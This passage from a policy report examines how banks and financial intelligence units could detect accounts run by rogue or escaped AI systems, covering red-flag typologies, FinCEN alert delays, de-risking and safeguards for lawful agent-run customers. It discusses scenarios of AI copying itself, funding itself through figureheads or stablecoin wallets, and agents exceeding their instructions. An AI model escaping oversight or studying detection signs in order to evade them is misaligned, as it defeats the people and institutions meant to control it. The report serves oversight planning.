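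These sources would be least useful for an AI-run company with satisfied customers, a willing figurehead and no developer looking for it. The police would also treat such a company as a low priority. Strom and colleagues excluded from their main study more than 135 small attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups. The authorities foiled none of them, and the researchers note that investigators usually give such attacks less attention. They would probably give even less to a company that had harmed nobody.

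A good lead would still have to arrive early, because banks normally have two weeks to answer a 314(a) request. The Treasury has sometimes cut that to two days in emergencies, but two days could be too slow for an AI that was already copying itself.

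## How long official warning signs take to appear

A lead about one AI system helps investigators follow that system, but banks would need a typology with red flags to find others. Governments have often published such typologies only after a crime had been common for years.

### How a typology is made

A typology usually starts with reports that banks and other firms have already filed. A recent example is *Crypto-Asset Misuse in Financial Crime* (2026), from Luxembourg's financial intelligence unit, the Cellule de Renseignement Financier. The unit's analysts sampled the cryptocurrency reports that firms had filed during 2025, partly by keyword search. They compared the transactions, customers, dates and products, sorted the cases into five categories, and described the typical signs of each. The study came out in August 2026, when its oldest reports could have been almost 20 months old.

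This method finds only patterns that someone has already reported as suspicious. It can also lead analysts to put a new kind of case in a familiar category. The Luxembourg analysts note, for example, that several accounts sharing an address or a device may belong to one person or an organised group. If an AI system were running those accounts, an analyst would probably classify them the same way.

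The FIU then publishes its red flags and explains how to label reports. In April 2025, FinCEN issued an advisory with 11 red flags for the funding of the terrorist group ISIS. It asked banks to write "ISIS-2025-A001" in two places on the reporting form and tick the box for terrorist financing. The heading above the red flags mistakenly referred to fentanyl ingredients, according to regreport.info's *FinCEN issuances focus on bulk cash smuggling into, out of Mexico* (2025). FinCEN presumably reused an earlier document, which suggests that drafting isn't the slow part.

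Each bank's staff must then decide whether the red flags apply to its customers, turn them into monitoring rules, test the rules and train analysts to recognise the pattern.

### Six patterns

The table shows how long each of six patterns existed before FinCEN published a warning devoted to it. Most of the publication dates come from FinCEN's list.

| Pattern | Early evidence | FinCEN's warning | Gap |
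|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | CryptoLocker spreads, September 2013 | October 2020 | 7 years |
| Cryptocurrency investment scams | FBI warns the public, September 2021 | September 2023 | 2 years |
| Deepfake identity fraud | Banks' reports start to rise, 2023 | November 2024 | 11 to 22 months |
| Scam payments through cryptocurrency kiosks | FBI warns the public, November 2021 | August 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
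| Chinese money-laundering networks | Earliest reports in FinCEN's analysis, January 2020 | August 2025 | 5 years 7 months |
| Payments directed by foreign agents | Earliest reports in FinCEN's total, 2021 | October 2026 | 5 to 6 years |

The gaps depend heavily on the starting date. For ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, the table starts with CryptoLocker because it was an early program to collect bitcoin ransoms on a large scale. But the first known ransomware was mailed on infected floppy disks in 1989, and counting from then would make the gap almost 31 years.

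The FBI's warnings probably came after many victims had lost money, so the true gaps for investment scams and kiosks (machines that exchange cash for cryptocurrency) are likely longer. The starting date for deepfakes is the year FinCEN saw reports begin to increase, according to CU Times (2024). The researcher Jon Bateman had assessed the threat deepfakes posed to the financial system in July 2020, more than four years before FinCEN's alert. The starting date in the last two rows is only the beginning of the period FinCEN chose to study. The table also leaves out any patterns FinCEN has never warned about.

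Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Alert and Notice to Support New Fraud Prevention Measures* (2026) gives the title of the October 2026 alert as "Alert on Risks Associated with Foreign-Agent-Directed Transactions". The agents are intermediaries abroad, not AI systems. They tell a US money services business to pay someone else, supposedly a supplier or partner, which can hide who benefits from the payment. Reports on such payments from 2021 to 2025 totaled more than $8 billion, but EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026) explains that this total can include lawful transfers and failed attempts, and FinCEN gives no count of separate payments. FinCEN asks banks and other firms to label these reports "FIN2026FOREIGNAGENT", so any future alert about AI agents would need a clearly different search term.

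Banks had noticed some of the patterns of Chinese money-laundering networks long before FinCEN published its red flags for them. By then, FinCEN had five years of bank reports to analyse, 137,153 in total, covering $312 billion in suspicious transactions, according to regreport.info's *Chinese money launderers in U.S., used by Mexico-based drug cartels* (2025). A financial intelligence unit that wanted to describe AI-controlled accounts with no principal would have no such collection, because banks have had no reason to label reports that way.

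FinCEN can issue warnings much faster after a public event. On 15 July 2020, hackers took over famous people's Twitter accounts and used them to ask for bitcoin, and FinCEN published an alert the next day. It warned banks about Russian sanctions evasion 11 days after the invasion of Ukraine, and about Hamas's funding 13 days after the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. In all three cases, FinCEN already knew whom or what banks should look for. For example, the United States had listed Hamas as a terrorist organisation in 1997, so FinCEN did not have to recognise a new threat before warning banks in 2023.

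### From an alert to a working rule

Banks don't necessarily start using red flags once they are published. No regulator appears to measure how long banks take to do so, which makes this second delay harder to estimate.

FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, approved 11 months after FinCEN's deepfake alert, provides some evidence. It describes a "persistent lag in technology adoption" and says that many monitoring systems were still badly equipped to detect synthetic media. But the study covers many countries, so some of the banks using those systems may never have read the American alert.

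Cryptocurrency investment scams are a more encouraging case. FinCEN later identified 33,904 reports from banks and other firms, an average of about 1,200 a month, so many of these firms clearly responded to the 2023 alert. The total doesn't show how soon they started, but FinCEN could show this by publishing monthly counts for each search term.

Even good red flags may not stop the crime. In September 2026, three years after the alert, FinCEN published an analysis of how scam victims raise the money they send. They tend to empty their savings, sell investments and then borrow, and their banks can often see this, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* (2026). Banks had reported about $6.4 billion in suspected scam activity. An AI system that earned its money lawfully would not show this pattern of withdrawals, sales and borrowing.

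Banks would also have to change what they look for. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a study of sanctions evasion for RUSI, finds that banks' customer checks still concentrate on suspicious behaviour by humans. Detection software can change quickly, as Stripe's updates against card testing showed, but Stripe had a stream of new attacks to learn from.

### What officials have written about AI agents

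FATF's study is the most prominent official account of AI and money laundering. It grew out of a meeting in June 2025, and FATF's members approved it that October (FATF, 2025). It was public by late January 2026, when the Isle of Man's gambling regulator described it as recent in *FATF release AI and Deepfake Horizon Scan* (2026). FATF calls the study a "horizon scan", an early look at risks that may grow, so FATF didn't wait for a large collection of cases before producing it.

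The study defines AI agents as systems that can make decisions and act without human intervention. In its scenarios, criminals use them to forge business records, move money through many accounts, manage people who lend their accounts, and research ways round sanctions. None of the scenarios involves an AI with no human principal. The closest to rogue AI activity is a laundering operation run with "minimal human oversight" by agents that a criminal organisation set up. FATF also considers a future AI with human-like reasoning, but only as something that criminals might use.

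FATF offers red flags for deepfakes, drawn from national financial intelligence units (FIUs), but none for AI agents. The deepfake red flags include money that leaves an account as soon as it arrives, several people using the same device, and an IP address that doesn't match the customer's profile. The first would be a poor guide to rogue agents, because many lawful agents also spend money soon after receiving it.

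No FIU appears to have published a typology of AI-controlled accounts by December 2026. FinCEN's list of publications had no title on the subject as of June, and the Luxembourg study has no category for such accounts. AUSTRAC's *Money laundering update 2026* (2026), from Australia's FIU, predicts that AI will broaden existing risks without becoming a separate channel for laundering. FinCEN sends banks some advisories that it doesn't publish, so a confidential warning may exist.

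Other official work aims to help firms control the AI agents they use. In October 2026 a global financial watchdog advised firms to set clear triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). That wouldn't help a bank recognise a customer's agent that nobody controls. Banks could use a private list of red flags, such as the one KPMG has published for agents that handle money, but without an official search term an FIU would struggle to collect the resulting reports.

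Arnold comes closer to describing rogue AI. His agents also start with human operators, but he points out that a network of agents might keep working after police arrest those operators, at which point a criminal's AI system would have become a rogue one. He recommends that FATF explicitly ask countries to assess how vulnerable they are to autonomous agents. Those assessments could include agents with no operator, which would be a modest first step towards a typology.

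### Writing red flags before the first case

FIUs could try to write red flags without waiting for a real case. Bateman's work on deepfakes suggests that experts can sometimes describe a threat years before FinCEN acts on it. In a footnote, FATF suggests testing agents' behaviour with synthetic data, as one of several ways to detect automated laundering.

A controlled test could work as follows:

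1. With several banks' permission, researchers open test accounts and let agents run small businesses through them. Half of the agents have an owner who supervises them and can pause them. The other half have nobody in that role, although the researchers can still shut everything down.
2. The researchers look for differences between the two groups in the records that banks already hold.
3. The banks count how many of their real customers show the same signs.
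4. The FIU keeps only signs that are much more common in the unsupervised group and rare among real customers.

Such a test might well find nothing useful, as happened when the large US banks tried to profile terrorist operatives. Any signs it found might not apply to an AI system that had arranged its own finances.

The other danger is that a warning will cover too much lawful activity. FinCEN's November 2025 alert covered money that people send abroad, even though FinCEN said that the vast majority of such payments from the United States are legitimate. US-resident immigrants sent more than $72 billion abroad in 2024. A similarly broad alert about AI agents could make many ordinary businesses look suspicious.

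Suppose the new red flags matched one in 1,000 of the 10 million lawful agent-run accounts in the earlier example. Banks would have to review 10,000 alerts, at a cost of about $1.5 million. If they filed one report for every 25 alerts, the FIU would receive 400 reports, which a small team could read. But a prominent government warning might make banks more cautious. If they reported half of the alerts, the team would receive 5,000 reports, possibly none about a rogue account. The financial cost would still be small. The main harm would fall on lawful firms that lost their accounts through de-risking.

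Publishing the red flags could also make them less useful, since FATF warns that criminals may use AI to study typologies and avoid the signs they describe. An FIU could reduce both risks by sending draft red flags confidentially to a few banks for a fixed period, then dropping them if they produced nothing. FinCEN has withdrawn warnings before, including two 2024 alerts about violence by Israeli settlers that it rescinded in January 2025. This was shortly after a change of administration, so politics was a more likely reason than a review of how well the alerts worked.

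A safer plan would be to prepare an alert in advance and publish it when the first case is confirmed. FinCEN could reserve a search term, agree with AI developers on how they would report an escaped model, and draft the parts that don't depend on the details of the case. Banks could use simulated accounts to check that their software can apply new rules quickly. The response to the Twitter hack suggests that FinCEN could then publish the alert within a day.

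Luxembourg has two faster formats that could supplement a full typology. Its FIU, the Cellule de Renseignement Financier (CRF), issues short trend alerts such as *Business Email Compromise (BEC) targeting the investment sector*, which it based on reports from "recent months". It also has a new system for warning firms about particular accounts. After a confirmed case, an FIU could use a similar system to circulate the AI's known accounts while analysts worked on more general signs. Acting quickly also risks mistakes. Arendt's *CRF and fraudulent bank accounts*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the FIU doesn't guarantee that its information is correct and that the law includes no specific remedy for someone it flags by mistake.

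Red flags based on a single case, like the FBI's profile of the 9/11 hijackers, might catch only an exact repeat. But if an AI copies itself, banks would most urgently need to find exact repeats.

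## What to do with a flagged account

Most accounts that match a new red flag will probably be lawful, so a bank needs responses that do little harm when the flag is wrong. It has six main options.

| Response | Cost to an innocent customer | What it reveals to the account's controller | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Some privacy | Nothing | The bank |
| Ask for a responsible person | A few minutes, or a trip to a branch | That the bank has questions | The bank |
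| Limit payments | Late bills and lost orders | The limit, once a payment fails | The bank, under the account's terms |
| Report | Privacy, and perhaps a later investigation | Nothing, since reports are secret | The bank, which must report activity that meets the legal test |
| Hold funds | Missed wages and rent | That something is wrong, but often not what | Usually a court or government agency |
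| Close | The account, and perhaps the chance of another | That the bank wants the customer gone | The bank, under its contract |

A bank needn't take these steps in order of severity. The four steps other than watching and reporting alert whoever controls the account, who could then move the money. A bank that suspects a serious case may therefore do better to report it before asking questions. US police sometimes ask a bank in writing to keep an account open so they can follow the money, though the bank can refuse.

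Holding funds can do a lot of damage quickly. A British bank that reports suspected laundering can ask the National Crime Agency for permission to make a payment. It must then hold the payment for up to seven working days while the agency decides, and for another 31 days if the agency refuses. The bank may commit an offence if it tells the customer about the report, so an honest firm could miss its payroll without learning why. A bank has no obvious legal ground to hold the funds of an AI-run company with lawful income.

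The harm also depends on how many innocent customers the bank treats the same way. In the earlier example, the payment software alone flags about 1,100 lawful accounts for every rogue one. If answering a question from the bank costs each customer $20 in lost time, questioning all of them costs about $22,000 per rogue account. If a hold costs each customer $5,000, the total is about $5.6 million. Both costs per customer are guesses, but they show why a bank should place holds only on accounts with much stronger evidence against them.

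### What a bank learns by asking for a person

Asking is cheap for the bank too. At $100 an hour for staff time, a ten-minute call costs about $17, while a full investigation and report costs $2,141.

Calling the account holder is most useful when an agent has misused its principal's account, because the principal can immediately say that they never approved the payments. A call may also expose a criminal earner if nobody matches the identity on file. But a coached figurehead can answer every question, and there may be nobody to call about a self-custodied wallet.

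A voice on the phone may not belong to a person. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that AI agents have called banks directly. Asking the customer to pause the agent is a better test than asking them to visit a branch, because most people could do it from home. A branch visit would be hard for many disabled customers and for account owners who live abroad. If nobody responds, a temporary spending limit is more proportionate than closing the account.

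### Why banks close accounts instead of checking them

A bank has little reason to keep a customer who costs more to check than they bring in. Roughly speaking, an account is worth keeping if

annual profit > reviews per year × cost per review + chance of missing a crime × penalty

Suppose a small firm's account earns the bank $200 a year. One review at $150 leaves $50. If there is also a one-in-100,000 chance of a $10 million penalty for missing a crime, that risk costs an average of $100, and the bank loses money on the account. A bank can therefore have good reason to drop a customer it believes to be honest. All of these figures except the $150 are invented.

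The US Treasury studied de-risking, in which banks drop risky customers, in a 2023 strategy that Congress had ordered. U.S. Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) names profitability as the main factor. The cost of anti-money-laundering checks was also a key factor, according to ICBA's *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023), a summary from a trade body for small banks. The law firm Davis Polk objected that the strategy downplayed the government's own role in causing de-risking. The two explanations are compatible, since government rules are a large part of what makes these customers unprofitable.

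The strategy found that de-risking mainly affected three groups:

- **Small and medium-sized money transmitters**, which immigrants often use to send money home.
- **Charities** working in high-risk countries.
- **Foreign banks that make few payments through US banks.** They need an account at a US bank, an arrangement called correspondent banking, to make dollar payments for their own customers.

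All three send money across borders, which banks consider risky, and many bring in little revenue. Thomson Reuters traces the problem to the months after the 2001 attacks, when banks began to see embassies, money transmitters and charities as too risky or too expensive to serve. It later spread to correspondent banking, and people in some regions could no longer receive money from relatives in the United States.

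Somali-American money transmitters fared especially badly. Just Security argues that one bank may reasonably refuse a customer whose risk it can't manage, but that the public has a more serious problem when nearly every bank refuses the same customers. It suggests that the government share some of the risk with banks. The Treasury's proposals were milder and included looking for ways to give customers longer notice before a bank closes their account, according to Orrick (2023).

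AI-run firms could easily end up in the same position. They may make thousands of tiny payments, which trigger many alerts and earn the bank little profit. Every bank would also be equally unsure who controls the firms.

### Fair-access rules since August 2025

The Trump administration has treated account closures mainly as a form of discrimination. An executive order of 7 August 2025 directed regulators to stop considering "reputation risk" (the danger that a customer will damage the bank's public image), to prohibit politicised account closures and to have banks reinstate affected customers (Nelson and Moran, *Executive Order Briefing*, 2025). The order's definition of "debanking" covers restrictions based on political or religious beliefs, or on lawful business activities that a bank disfavours for political reasons (Cooley, *Executive Order Guarantees Efforts Against Debanking Will Continue*,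 2025).

Two of the main bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, turned part of the order into a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. The Federal Reserve had proposed its own version in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). The joint rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), bars the two agencies from pressing a bank to drop a customer over political views, or solely over a lawful but politically disfavoured business. The rule restricts only the regulators, so banks can still choose their customers. The agencies may still act against illicit finance, but may not use it as a pretext for pressing banks to drop customers on those grounds.

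In October 2026 the OCC reported that all nine of the largest national banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to restrict customers over their beliefs or lawful business (Newsroom America, *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, called this "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination, a stronger claim than the finding that policies "may have led" to it. Experts saw political motives in the report (Compliance Week, *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report*, 2026).

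Running a company with AI agents is a lawful business activity, but the order would probably protect such a company only if the bank's objection was political. A bank that refused agents because of fraud or unclear liability would have a good defence. Banks should still be careful about the conditions they set. In its preliminary findings, the OCC (2025) criticised a bank that would deal with certain gun makers and shops only if they followed the bank's idea of best practice. A bank that required AI-run firms to name someone who can pause the agents would need to tie that condition to a specific risk.

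The joint rule also gives a reason not to treat every agent-run account as high risk. It says that a regulator's action may be improperly motivated if it cuts a lawful business off from banking entirely, because the real risks are unlikely to be so uniformly high. The risks are surely also unlikely to be uniformly high across agent-run accounts, whose customers include both grocery-shopping assistants and companies renting hundreds of chips.

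### Banks that already block agents

Several large US banks announced restrictions on AI agents in October 2026, a month after Meta launched its personal assistant Muse. JPMorgan said it was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). Citi has a similar ban but still lets customers give some outside services read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo are also blocking agents and changing their terms of service. Some merchants object to agents too, and in November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts.

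The banks' restrictions are much milder than closing accounts, since customers can still make payments themselves. The banks also have some reason for concern, as Axios reported that agents had reached customers' accounts and that some appeared to have exceeded their instructions. That would be a misused-account case that banks noticed themselves. But Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

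Banks also have a commercial motive to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash from a current account paying about 0.1% to one paying 3.3% or more. Albu cites an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% on these would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. The head of Wells Fargo called such worries completely exaggerated, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news service. Even so, a customer can't easily tell whether a ban protects their money or the bank's profits. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, Albu reports, so they are unlikely to press banks to explain them.

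### Who would lose access

If banks went further and rated all agent-run accounts as high risk, large companies could probably negotiate exceptions, but small firms that use agents in place of a bookkeeper could not. Disabled people who rely on an agent to read statements or fill in forms might lose the ability to bank without another person's help. Migrants might lose an agent that translates for them, and some already depend on money transmitters that banks avoid. Nobody appears to have measured how many people in these groups use agents for banking, so the size of the harm is unknown.

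Developers would be affected early because their test payments look strange. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino point out that a new online product needs a domain name, servers and a payment processor before its first sale. If a bank froze the founder's account, the business could lose several of these services at once.

### Whether exclusion drives agents out of sight

Critics of de-risking argue that it makes crime harder to detect, because customers who lose their accounts move their money somewhere less regulated. The Treasury reached the same conclusion in 2023, according to ICBA's summary. Al-Qaeda similarly turned to couriers and informal transfers after UN sanctions, although sanctions target particular people and de-risking affects whole groups. The evidence that de-risking makes crime harder to detect is therefore fairly good, but the size of the effect is hard to establish because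 regulated firms have no records of the money after it leaves them.

Agents would have an easier alternative to bank accounts than charities or migrants did, because a stablecoin wallet doesn't require a bank. Investigators would lose the customer files and named person that come with a bank account, but they would gain a public record of payments and, for some tokens, an issuer that can freeze them.

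Agents can also become less visible without leaving the bank. If a bank offers agents no approved access, some customers will give an agent their own password, and its activity will appear under the customer's login. Tom's Hardware reports that banks already struggle to tell such agents from people. The brokerage Charles Schwab is trying to avoid this. According to 财联社, it blocks unauthorised agents and plans a controlled connection that would let outside AI models read balances and investment research but not transfer money.

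One reasonable argument for exclusion is that if nearly all lawful agents obeyed a ban, any agent that remained would deserve attention. Suppose 99% of the 10 million lawful agent-run accounts stopped using agents and all 100 rogue ones continued. The payment software would then flag 90 rogue accounts and 1,000 lawful ones, and its precision would rise from 0.09% to about 8%. But 9.9 million customers would have to give up a lawful service, and registration could raise precision as much without a ban. The October reports also suggest that many customers ignore such bans.

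### Safeguards for lawful customers

Spending limits that rise with evidence of human control would probably do the most good. For example, a bank could let any agent spend up to, say, $1,000 a month, and up to $10,000 if a named person had shown that they could pause it. Above that, the bank would repeat the test regularly and ask where the money came from. An agent that costs $10 a day to run would stay in the lowest tier, the web-design company with the $9,000 server bill would need the middle one, and a server with eight AI chips, at about $11,700 a month, would need the highest. The limits would have to apply to all of a customer's accounts combined. A figurehead could still pass the test, but most customers would keep their accounts, and the bank's staff could concentrate on the few able to fund serious damage.

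An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision. That person can't reveal whether a SAR exists, but can still let the customer show that they control the agent. US customers have no general right to such an appeal. When the OCC and the FDIC consulted on their rule, some people asked for written reasons and a way to correct mistaken closures, but the agencies said both were outside its scope. Customers can complain through the OCC's website, but that is little help to a firm that needs to pay wages within days. Britain offers more protection. Payment firms there must normally give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account opened since 28 April 2026, with exceptions for suspected crime.

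The two agencies also declined a proposal to make banks report every account closure for publication in annual statistics. Banks could still publish their own figures on how many agent-run accounts they flagged, restricted and later restored. If a bank closed 1,000 accounts and restored 150 on appeal, at least 15% of the closures were probably mistakes. The true share could be much higher, since many customers would never appeal.

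Registered agents also need some protection, or their owners will have little reason to register them. A bank could promise not to restrict a registered agent's account just because it is automated, as long as the named person pauses the agent when asked.
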